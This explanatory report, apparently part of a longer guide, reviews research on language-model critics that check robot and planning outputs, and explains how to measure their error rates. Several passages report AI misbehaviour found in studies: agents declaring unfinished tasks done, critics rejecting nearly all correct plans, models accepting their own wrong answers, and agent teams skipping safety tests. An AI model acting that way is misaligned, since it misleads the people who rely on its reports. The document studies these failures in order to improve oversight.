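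Another option is to ask a person, who can look at the table and settle facts that neither model can check. The question should be specific, because people can answer "Is the drawer open?" more reliably than "Is this 12-step plan correct?" In a block-sorting experiment by Mandi and colleagues, a robot and a human partner succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the robot's mistakes and in 13 of 20 when the person did not. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the difficulty came from faulty object detection.

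The program can also send the plan to another check that can resolve the open objection. For example, a simulator can test whether a bottle will hit a can, but it can't resolve an objection about which can the user wanted.

### Responsibility for the final decision

Adding a critic might also make each model less careful, because each could leave problems for the other to catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) studied this effect, known as diffusion of responsibility, in teams of Claude models. The tasks were building two pieces of software and writing ten kinds of consulting proposal, and none involved robots or planner–critic pairs.

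In one software task, the models had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Catching nearly every case conflicted with keeping costs low. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

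The teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed cases and try to fix them. In a statistical analysis across five models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. The experiment did not assign the behaviours at random, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. In the other software task, a news recommender, the behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

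In some conditions, a coder could finish a piece of work only after a reviewer had approved it, much as a planner needs a critic's approval. This did not reliably close the gap with the single agent, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for overall safety, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. This brought the teams back to about the single agent's level on the sepsis task. It also worked for most models on the recommender, but with Opus 4.6 the team remained 8 points behind.

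The comparison with robot planning is loose, because those reviewers approved parts of a program while a robot's critic normally reads the whole plan. But developers of a planner–critic pair can test for the same effect by running the planner on the same tasks with and without a sentence in its prompt saying that a critic will review its plans. If the sentence lowers the share of correct first plans, they should remove it. They can run the same test on a critic whose prompt mentions a later simulator check, comparing its false acceptance rate with and without the mention.

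## Measuring whether the critic catches its own model's errors

A critic's false acceptance rate depends heavily on which wrong plans it is tested on. Two papers with overlapping authors put the rate for GPT-4 on Blocksworld plans at 84% and 19%. Much of the difference comes from how the plans were collected.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and a second GPT-4 instance checked them. The planner's prompt contained the rules in English and one solved example. The critic's prompt contained the rules, the problem and the plan, but did not specify a format for objections. The loop ended when the critic accepted a plan or after 15 rounds, and VAL then checked the final plan.

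| Method | Correct final plans | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 40% | 1.00 |
| With GPT-4 as critic | 55% | 3.48 |
| With VAL as critic | 88% | 4.18 |

The critic accepted 92 of the 100 final plans, but only 54 of those were correct. The other eight problems ran out of rounds, and one of their final plans was correct. The critic therefore accepted 38 of the 45 wrong final plans, or 84%.

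This figure makes the critic look more lenient than it was on individual plans. When the critic accepts a wrong plan, the loop ends and the plan is counted. When it rejects a wrong plan, the planner writes a new one, and the rejection is counted only if it came in the last round. At 3.48 rounds per problem, the critic read about 348 plans and rejected about 256 of them, but the count includes only eight of those rejections. If the other 248 rejected plans were all wrong, the critic accepted 38 of 293 wrong plans, or 13%. Across all its verdicts, the critic could therefore have accepted anywhere from 13% to 84% of the wrong plans.

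If the planner never finds a correct plan, a critic that accepts 13% of wrong plans would accept one within 15 independent rounds about 88% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁵).

The same selection makes the false rejection rate look lower than it is. The measured rate was 1 in 55, but whenever the critic rejected a correct plan before the last round, a later plan replaced it and the false rejection wasn't counted.

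Of the 92 approved plans, 38 (41%) were wrong, which is the most useful figure for someone about to run a robot. This error rate depends on the whole loop, including the planner and the round limit, so to compare two critics, or two prompts for the same critic, we need their verdicts on a fixed set of plans.

### A fixed set of plans

In 2024, Stechly and colleagues collected five plans for each of 100 Blocksworld problems: a correct one, one with an impossible action, one that can be carried out but doesn't reach the goal, a random one, and one written by GPT-4. When GPT-4 judged these plans, it accepted 64 of the 345 wrong ones (18.6%) and rejected 24 of the 155 correct ones (15.5%).

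Their breakdown by kind of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances, not 64, so the overall rate is only approximate. The breakdown is still more informative than the total:

| Wrong plans | Number | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared: random actions | 100 | 0 |
| Prepared: runs but misses the goal | 100 | 2 |
| Prepared: impossible action | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-4's own: impossible action | 40 | 15 |
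| GPT-4's own: runs but misses the goal | 5 | 2 |

GPT-4 accepted 11% of the prepared wrong plans and 38% of its own. Much of this gap arises because the two sets contained different kinds of errors, so it is only weak evidence that a model overlooks its own mistakes in particular. The prepared set included random actions, which are easy to reject, and a planner rarely writes anything that bad. Of GPT-4's own 45 wrong plans, 40 contained an impossible action, which was also the kind of error it missed most often in the prepared set. If the prepared errors had occurred in the same proportions as GPT-4's own, it would have accepted about 27% of them. The rest of the gap could be chance, because 45 plans is a small sample.

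The critic's error rates on the planner's own plans are nevertheless a better guide to how a loop will perform than its overall error rates. For a planner that is right 40% of the time, the formula in the previous section predicts that 75% of accepted plans will be correct, given the overall error rates of 18.6% and 15.5%. With the rates on GPT-4's own plans, it predicts 63%, which is much closer to the 59% that the 2023 loop produced.

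### Three tasks that self-critique made worse

Stechly and colleagues also ran the full loop on four tasks. The Blocksworld result was again 55%, but they had presented preliminary results at a workshop in 2023, so this is probably the same experiment and not a second confirmation. Accuracy fell on the other three tasks.

| Task | One attempt | With GPT-4 as critic | False acceptance | False rejection |
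|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The critic rejected nearly every plan in Mystery Blocksworld, including 97% of the correct ones, so its false acceptance rate was lowest there. In graph coloring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. The planner then replaced these answers with new ones, which were usually worse, until the rounds ran out. The fall in accuracy from 16% to 2% is too large to be luck, while the other two falls were two and four problems out of 100.

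Many of the objections were also false. In both versions of Blocksworld, GPT-4 often misstated whether a precondition held. It rejected 25 of the 40 plans in which it had written an impossible action, but it never correctly identified the first such action and its unmet preconditions. In graph coloring, about half of the 500 critiques mentioned a connection that did not exist. GPT-4 typically picked two points of the same color and wrongly stated that they were connected.

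A robot's critic can give a wrong reason for its verdict, for example by objecting that the gripper is full when an earlier step has emptied it. Even if the verdict is right, the planner may then repair a step that was fine, so it is worth scoring the reasons separately from the verdicts.

### Why later results were better

Two years after the first GPT-4 experiment, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* reported much larger gains, such as a rise from 49.8% to 85.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld problems of the same size. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 gained 15 points in the first study, and GPT-4o gained 21 in the later one from a similar starting level. The earlier authors stressed how far the critic fell short of VAL, while Bohnet and colleagues focused on its improvement over the planner alone.

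Some real difference remains between the critics. GPT-4 achieved 31% of the gain that VAL did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 86%. The difference has at least four possible explanations.

#### Extra attempts

The first possibility is that the critic merely gives the planner more chances. Valmeekam and colleagues suggested this as a partial explanation for their 15-point gain. In a control from the 2024 results, GPT-4 answered each Blocksworld problem 15 times and the most common answer counted as final. Accuracy was 42%, barely above the 40% for one attempt. When VAL picked a correct plan from 15 fresh attempts, accuracy was 68%. The loop reached 55% with GPT-4 as the critic, so GPT-4's verdicts seem to have provided part of the benefit of a sound validator.

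Majority voting is an imperfect control because it works poorly when a problem has many slightly different correct plans. It also doesn't show what happens when the planner revises a plan after an uninformative rejection.

#### Examples for the planner

Bohnet and colleagues usually gave the planner 16 solved problems, while GPT-4 had one. More examples improve the first plans, but self-critique seems to help without them. Bohnet and colleagues gave the planner only one example in a collection of other planning domains, with 21 problems each. Self-critique raised accuracy from 26% to 79% in a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, from 45% to 62% in one about ferries, and from 5% to 91% in one about satellites. These gains probably overstate what a good planner would get, because starting points as low as 5% leave a lot of room for easy improvement.

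#### Step-by-step state tracking

This explanation has the most direct support, because the Gemini critic lost nearly all of its gain when the detailed checking instructions were removed from its prompt and the model and loop stayed the same.

Stechly and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4 to reason before giving its verdict, which made the loop much more accurate in Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, but not in Blocksworld. In Game of 24, false acceptance fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and false rejection from 20.7% to 4.3%. The loop's accuracy rose from 3% to 32%, compared with 38% with a sound validator, although the critic wrote 17 times as much text. In Blocksworld, the critic became stricter, with false acceptance falling from 18.6% to 7.6% and false rejection rising from 15.5% to 23.9%, and the loop did no better (53% with reasoning, 55% without).

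#### Newer models

The two groups of studies also used different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after GPT-4 and may be better at following a plan through ten or more states. The gains varied between models even with the same prompt, so the model's ability must matter. But the prompt also changed between the two groups, so we can't tell from their results how much the model and the prompt each contributed.

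The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that self-critique works when the critic has the rules and the starting state, is told to work through every step, and is capable enough to do so accurately. A critic that lacks any of these may add little, and one that rejects too many correct plans can make the result worse.

### A critic for every action

In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested an action-by-action critic with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and it didn't help any of the four models.

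Their benchmark has 50 tasks in five domains, and ten of the tasks are unsolvable. Three of the domains, Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper, are standard. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The two new domains involve assigning hospital patients to beds and distributing traffic among servers. The agent uses tools to look up the task, the action rules and the current state, to carry out one action at a time, and to end the task by declaring it done or impossible. VAL checks every action against a hidden PDDL model, and the first action with a false precondition ends the run as a failure.

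The plain agent follows the ReAct pattern, writing brief reasoning before each call. In the version with a critic, a separate call to the same model reviews every action, and every claim that the task is finished or impossible, before it takes effect. The agent receives a reason with each rejection.

| Model | Plain agent | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% |
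| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 12.5% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% |

These are success rates on the 40 solvable tasks, with one run per task. None of the differences is statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, only a difference of at least 22.5 percentage points would have been significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

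The failures are more informative. The counts below pool the four models and follow from the published percentages.

| How the run ended | Plain agent | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | 37 | 31 |
| Broken precondition | 107 | 105 |
| Agent stopped without reaching the goal | 15 | 0 |
| Out of calls | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

The critic did almost nothing about broken preconditions. It reviewed every action, so it must have approved all 105 fatal ones. As in the 2023 experiment, we can't calculate a false acceptance rate from this, because each run ended at the first fatal action the critic approved and we don't know how many bad actions it had stopped before then.

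The critic did make a difference at the end of the task. The plain agent declared the task finished 15 times without having reached the goal, and the agent with a critic never did. On a robot, running out of time is usually safer than wrongly reporting a job as done. However, six fewer runs succeeded with the critic, and some of the 24 that ran out of calls may have failed because the critic kept rejecting correct actions or a correct claim that the task was finished.

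The critic increased the average number of tokens per run from 25,600 to 45,100, or about 1.8 times as many.

#### Impossible tasks

The ten impossible tasks are slightly changed versions of solvable ones. In one, the only truck in the destination city is missing. In another, neither gripper is free and neither holds a ball, so the robot can never pick one up. Across the four models, the plain agent correctly declared a task impossible in five of 40 runs, four of them with GPT-4o, while the agent with the critic never did.

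A critic can reject an action by finding one false precondition, but recognising an impossible task requires seeing that no sequence of actions will work. Reviewing proposals one at a time doesn't lead naturally to that conclusion. The agents rarely gave up too early. Across all the methods in the study, including those that wrote a whole plan in advance, only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks ended with a claim that the task was impossible.

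#### Limits of the design

The critic's task in this experiment was hard because it had to work out the current state from the history of actions. It couldn't look up the state, and the environment returned only an acknowledgement after each successful action. In 58% of the runs where an agent acted, the agent never looked up the state, so the history often contained no description of it beyond the summary in the task overview.

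The critic's prompt didn't make up for this. The critic had to judge whether the move was safe and valid, but most of its instructions concerned repeated actions, such as when to approve a second try after a formatting error. The prompt contained no list of rules and no instruction to write out the state. In these respects it was closer to the weakest Gemini prompt in the Blocksworld study than to the strongest.

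Each rejection also used up one of a limited number of calls. The limit was three times the length of the shortest solution or 20, whichever was larger, and the agent had no access to it. With a higher limit, some of the 24 runs might have succeeded, while others would probably have ended in a broken precondition.

GPT-4o served as a critic in both this study and the one by Bohnet and colleagues. It added 21 points when it reviewed complete Blocksworld plans with the rules and detailed instructions, but was associated with a loss of five points when it reviewed single actions with only the history. The tasks also differ, but the results are consistent with the view that how a critic is set up matters at least as much as whether one is added.

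It may also be better to write and check a complete plan before acting. In the same benchmark, GPT-4o solved 57.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in one go and 77.5% when it reasoned first, but only 40% when it acted step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent acting step by step could always match these results by looking up the task in four calls, writing the whole plan and then carrying it out, but the agents didn't use this option well.

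All four models answer without the long internal reasoning that newer models produce. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because reasoning models already do part of what a critic adds, and they caution that reasoning models may behave differently. Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise an impossible task. The researchers cite a 2024 test in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. But that test used o1-preview as a planner rather than a critic, and the model is now two years old.

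### Training the critic on mistakes

*Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to robotics by testing a critic in household simulations. At each step, the planner proposes 16 possible next actions, each with a short piece of reasoning. The critic judges each action five times, each time writing its reasoning and then "yes" or "no". The agent then takes the action with the largest share of "yes" verdicts.

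The planner and the critic both started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images and text. Singhi and colleagues trained the planner further on demonstrations of household tasks. They used two versions of the critic, one without further training and one trained on correct and incorrect actions. Demonstrations rarely include failures, so the researchers had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, rewrite successful runs with realistic mistakes, such as fetching the wrong object, putting it in the wrong place, or trying to switch on a microwave that needed opening first. o3 also explained whether each action was correct.

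| Benchmark and base model | Planner alone | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, Qwen 3B | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED, Qwen 3B | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED, Gemma 4B | 48% | 48% | 51% |

Both benchmarks test unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar kinds of task. The untrained critic made no difference in any of the three comparisons, and the trained critic gave a modest gain in all of them. On LangR tasks with more objects than in training, success rose from 25% to 34%. But on EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance, the Qwen planner's success rate fell from 48% to 41%.

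According to o3, which served as judge, a set of ten proposals for a LangR step contained at least one correct action 89% of the time, but the untrained critic couldn't pick one out reliably enough to help.

Singhi and colleagues also controlled for the extra computation. If the planner proposes *N* actions and the critic judges each one *M* times, a step takes *N* + *NM* calls, or 96 with 16 proposals and five verdicts on each. They compared this with sampling the same number of actions and taking the most common one. On EB-ALFRED, the trained critic did better with the same number of calls. Most of the calls can run in parallel, so the 96 calls took eight seconds, compared with three for a single action.

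These results are weaker evidence against untrained critics than they first appear, because the models were very small and the critic had less information about the tasks than the planner, which was trained on thousands of demonstrations. On other robot planning problems, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary self-checks, without any training, added 7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 13 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

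Much of the trained critic's knowledge came from o3, so it isn't a pure case of self-critique either. When the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-thinking wrote the training examples instead, success on LangR was 69%, so the method doesn't need the strongest teacher. The simulator carried out every chosen action through a perfect low-level controller, so the critic had no fumbled grasps to prevent.

Unlike the critics in the earlier sections, this one can't send a plan back. If all 16 proposals are bad, the robot still carries out the one with the highest score. A designer could add a minimum score, below which the robot stops or asks for help.

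### Testing a critic on one's own robot

The published error rates depend so much on the model, the prompt and the mix of errors that none will transfer reliably to a new robot. Most of the work in a direct test is collecting and labelling plans, which the designer can reuse for later versions.

#### The test set

The most important part of the test set is the planner's own plans. The designer runs the planner without a critic on a few hundred realistic tasks and sorts the resulting plans into correct and wrong, using a sound validator where one exists. Otherwise, people can label the plans, as long as they don't see the critic's verdicts first. The set should also include revised plans from later rounds, because a planner responding to objections may make different mistakes.

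A good planner may make few errors of some kinds, so it helps to add seeded ones. In the drawer example, the correct plan opens the drawer, puts the apple inside and then does the same with the mug. Small changes to it give one test case of each kind:

| Test case | Change to the plan or task | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | none | accept |
| Syntactic error | remove the location from `place(mug, drawer)` | reject |
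| Hallucination error | replace the mug with a spoon | reject |
| Logical error, precondition | grasp the apple before opening the drawer | reject |
| Logical error, goal | remove the last two steps | reject |
| Impossible task | lock the drawer, with no command to unlock it | say that no plan will work |

Each changed plan needs checking because some changes, such as moving the mug before the apple, leave the plan correct. The set of correct plans should also include some unusual ones, such as plans with an unnecessary but harmless step, because an overly strict critic is likely to reject them.

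If the designer uses some of these plans to improve the critic's prompt, the final measurement should use different plans. Otherwise, the prompt may fit the particular mistakes in the test.

#### The error rates

The critic first judges every plan in the set once, outside the loop. This avoids the selection problem in the 2023 experiment, because every verdict counts, whether or not it would have ended a loop. The main result is the false acceptance rate on the planner's own errors. The designer should also report the false acceptance rate for each kind of seeded error, with the false rejection rate alongside. An average over an arbitrary mix of seeded errors means little.

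Results for impossible tasks should also be reported separately. A critic that rejects ten plans in a row has prevented harm, but it hasn't told the user that the task is impossible.

It is worth checking whether the critic named the real fault in each plan it rejected. This check can be automated for seeded errors, because their locations are known. Running the critic several times on each plan would also show how often it changes its verdict.

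A small test can be misleading even when the critic makes no mistakes. If a critic accepts none of *n* wrong plans, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). That limit is 5% for 60 wrong plans and 1% for 300. If the measured rate is 20% on 100 wrong plans, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

#### The whole loop

The next step is to run the complete loop on new tasks and see whether it gives better plans than the planner could produce with the same resources. If the loop takes an average of three rounds, it uses about six calls per task. A fair comparison would therefore include:

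- the planner writing six plans, with a majority vote to choose one;
- the planner rereading and revising its own plan with the critic's rules in the prompt;
- a dummy critic that rejects plans at random, as often as the real one does, with the message "Check the plan again";
- a sound validator in the critic's place, if one is available.

The dummy critic shows how much of the gain comes from simply asking for another try. If it does as well as the real critic, the real critic's judgement adds nothing. The validator shows how much better the loop could be with perfect verdicts. ISR-LLM already allows replacing the critic with a validator.

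The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute. A critic that writes out the state after every step may use far more tokens than the planner, so it makes sense to match total tokens as well.

All the methods should run on the same tasks, so that the designer can count how many tasks succeed only with the critic and how many succeed only without it. The difference is the net gain. If the critic changes the outcome on 15% of tasks and the net gain is 5 percentage points, the designer needs roughly 470 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With the 40 solvable tasks in the October 2026 study, a gain of that size would almost certainly go undetected.

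The log should keep every plan, including the rejected ones, and every verdict. The designer can then count how many approved plans were wrong, how many correct plans the loop rejected, and how often it ran out of rounds. The designer should also repeat the test after any change to the planner, even if the critic stays the same, because the changed planner will make different mistakes.

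## Choosing the same model or a different one as critic

If tests show that the critic accepts too many of the planner's wrong plans, the designer can try a different model as the critic. Several studies have compared critique by a different model with self-critique, mostly on mathematics, general knowledge, documents and images. They tend to favour a different model, as long as it is good at the task. None of them tested a model's critique of its own robot plans.

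### What changes with a second instance

The critic can differ from the planner in its conversation, its instructions and its weights (the numbers set during training). In *MultiTalk*, the planner and the critic had separate conversations and different instructions but the same weights.

A separate conversation keeps the planner's reasoning out of the critic's context. Suppose the planner has written that it will open the drawer "on the way", with the apple already in the gripper. If the critic continues that conversation, it has this remark in its context and is more likely to agree with it. A fresh instance gets only the plan and the scene, but it has the same weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. If the model tends to overlook that a full gripper can't pull a handle, it will probably do so in both conversations.

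The designer can address a known weakness by adding the missing rule to the instructions, for example that open(drawer) needs an empty gripper. A critic with different weights may also catch errors caused by weaknesses nobody has noticed, unless it has the same ones.

Having the same model review its work in a new session may not help much by itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for planted errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that the same model had generated. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of objections that were correct, was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session that had produced the text. That difference could easily be chance. The new session also lacked the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new session. A second review in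 the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the new session.

Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the share of errors found by at least one review that were found by both. The overlap was 60% between a new-session review and an original-session review, 52% between two new-session reviews, and 62% between two original-session reviews. Starting a new session therefore seems to have had little effect on which errors the model noticed.

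### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of critics with different weights. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks: logic formulas, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. The main comparison covers the 21 models that had been through post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used the other 16, which had no post-training, to help study its effects.

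Each model solved the problems and also judged solutions from itself, another model in its family (such as a larger Llama 3), or a model from a different family.

Lu and colleagues compared these cases by verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. This measure is more useful than the critic's accuracy. If a planner is right 90% of the time, a critic that accepts every plan is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero. For the same planner, a critic that accepts 85% of correct plans and 30% of wrong ones is right 83.5% of the time, but about 96% of the plans it accepts are correct, so its gain is about 6 points.

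Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

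Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity between models explains this by measuring how closely the solutions of 12 models resembled each other. The critic accepted more wrong answers when the solver's answers were more similar to the critic's. Across model families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain.

Models trained to reason at length gained almost nothing from self-checking, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A word like "wait" doesn't prove that a useful check followed, and four model families are too few to establish the cause. But most current planners also reason before they answer, so self-checking may help them less than it helped GPT-4o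 in *MultiTalk*.

The averages probably overstate the benefit of switching families, because gain depends on the solver as well as the critic. A critic that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones produces a gain of 35 points for a solver that is right 40% of the time, but less than 8 points for one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model checking itself therefore has little room for improvement, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker. Weaker solvers' mistakes may also be easier to spot, which would lower the false acceptance rate.

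Models with different brand names may still be similar. The DeepSeek models in this study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the "cross-family" pairs consist of two Qwen-based models.

Gains also varied by task. They were larger in mathematics and logic than in questions that depend on recalling facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Tracking whether a gripper is empty is closer to logic, while deciding whether a bowl can go in the microwave is closer to recall. A critic is therefore likely to help more with errors in tracking the robot's state, whether it uses the same model as the planner or a different one.

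### Whether models favour their own errors

A critic that uses the same model as the planner may accept the planner's errors because it is lenient in general, because those errors are hard for any critic to spot, or because it shares the planner's blind spots. Only shared blind spots are a reason to prefer a different model over a stricter prompt. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated the three explanations in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images.

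Six small open models that read images and text answered questions from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh conversation, without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 judgements. A statistical model accounted for how lenient each critic was and how readily the critics in general accepted each model's errors.

All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. At these ratios, a critic that accepts half of the comparable errors from other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

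Part of this is ordinary self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output whether or not it is right. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the models also favoured their own correct answers. The preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers on average, but this difference varied widely between models. It was 26 points for Gemma 4, while Phi-4's preference was stronger for correct answers.

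Jin and colleagues also tested a stronger form of independence by having the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Hiding the planner's work therefore doesn't make two attempts by the same model independent.

They had more success when they narrowed the question. In their method, MirageCheck, the model first produces a rival answer and identifies a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original. A fresh instance then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and a final call decides which answer the observation supports. The same model carries out every step. The table gives averages over the six models and five datasets, with the last column calculated from the published figures.

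| Method, all with the same model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 73% | 84% |
| Answer again, then compare | 90% | 95% |
| Self-grounded verification | 59% | 74% |
| MirageCheck | 40% | 62% |

Andrade and colleagues' self-grounded verification has the model write down what to expect before it sees the attempt. MirageCheck distinguishes right from wrong answers better than the other methods, but it still accepts 40% of the wrong ones and rejects more than a third of the correct ones. In a five-turn loop of checking and revising, accuracy stayed at its starting level of about 41% with MirageCheck but fell to 39% with the ordinary check.

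For a robot plan, a similar check would ask a fresh instance "Is the gripper empty just before step 2?" without showing it the planner's explanation of why step 2 should work. Nobody seems to have tested this on robots. The results come from small models and fine medical details. In a side comparison, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on everyday ones. The rates won't carry over to text plans, but the experiment's design would.

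### Self-checking in mathematical proofs

Results for stronger models are less clear. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 29 models could identify correct and incorrect steps in 200 proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the proofs for recent competition problems, and mathematical experts had labelled all 1,860 steps for comparison. A proof resembles a plan in that one bad step can invalidate everything after it.

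Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked proofs written by all three models. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the others' proofs. Pandit and colleagues connect this apparent blind spot with earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves, but Gemini's errors may have been harder to find, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs. All three critics, including Claude, found errors most easily in Claude's proofs.

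Gemini showed some sign of self-preference, accepting 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. If the same held for robot plans, a critic from a different model family than the planner would reject more correct steps.

The critic's ability made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 79% of wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 44%, GPT-4.1 about 14% and Llama 3.3 70B about 10%. These figures are calculated from the published averages. The weakest critics passed nearly every step, whichever model had written it. If Gemini were the planner, using Llama 3.3 as the critic instead of Gemini itself would be a mistake, even though the two models are unrelated.

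The three models also judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. A critic that accepted every step would be right only as often as the steps were correct, so self-checking added some information even here.

### A fresh session or a different model

Song's study gives the most direct comparison between the same model in a new session and a different model. Each of the 30 texts contained five planted errors. The outside critics were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each was tested both with and without the original request.

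| Critic | F1 without the request | F1 with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

None of the outside critics was significantly better than the new Claude session without the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smallest of them, scored slightly lower. GPT-5.4 did much better than Claude on the tutorials, but Claude had the highest score on the programs.

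Combining two models showed a clearer benefit. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two new Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%). Song repeated each type of review three times, and every mixed pair found more errors than any pair of Claude reviews.

But this doesn't show that the benefit came from using different models, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better critic. On the 29 texts where the comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models also missed the same 65 of the 150 errors, more than the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent.

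There are other reasons to treat these results cautiously. Song is the study's only author, and the records are incomplete. The Claude reviews have no raw output to check them against, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. A program decided which findings matched the planted errors, partly by comparing keywords in Korean. In the run behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings. Claude had also inserted the errors deliberately, rather than making them while trying to write a good text.

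### The closest evidence from robotics

Hariharan and colleagues made the closest comparison in robotics, pairing each of four critics with each of four planners on household action sequences. The table gives each critic's F1 score when the planner was the same model, and its average F1 score with the other three planners.

| Critic | Same model as planner | Other models as planner |
|---|---|---|
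| o4-mini | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 93.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.6% | 84.9% |

Three of the four critics scored slightly higher when the planner was the same model. Hariharan and colleagues suggest that each model applies consistent standards in both roles, so it may find its own critiques easier to apply. But because the original sequences came from people, the table can't show whether a critic would overlook its own model's planning mistakes. The choice of critic made a bigger difference than whether it matched the planner. As a critic, Gemini 2.5 scored above 90% with every planner, while DeepSeek-R1 never scored above 81%.

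Researchers who evaluate agents sometimes avoid self-judging by choosing a different model as the judge from the start. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses Gemma 4 to score other models' plans for simulated household tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to score Gemma 4's plans. It doesn't compare either judge with self-judging. It also keeps the two judges' scores separate, because one judge may be stricter than the other. The same precaution applies to a robot's logs, because a rise in the acceptance rate after the designer changes the critic may not mean that the plans have improved.

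### Reasons to keep the same model

The strongest reason to use the same model is that a good alternative may not be available. If the planner is already the best model the designer can use, any other critic will be weaker. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that a judge may be unable to tell whether a plan is correct unless the judge has proved better than the planner. This requirement seems too strict, since checking a plan can be easier than writing one, but the risk is real. In that work, GPT-5-mini judged plans by the stronger GPT-5.4. When it judged the same plans three times, the measured success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven tasks, and by 12 on one of them.

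Using one model is also simpler. On the robot's computer, the planner and the critic can share one copy of the weights in memory, while a second model needs its own copy. If the models run in the cloud, using a second provider adds another service that can fail or change, and sends images or descriptions of someone's home to another company.

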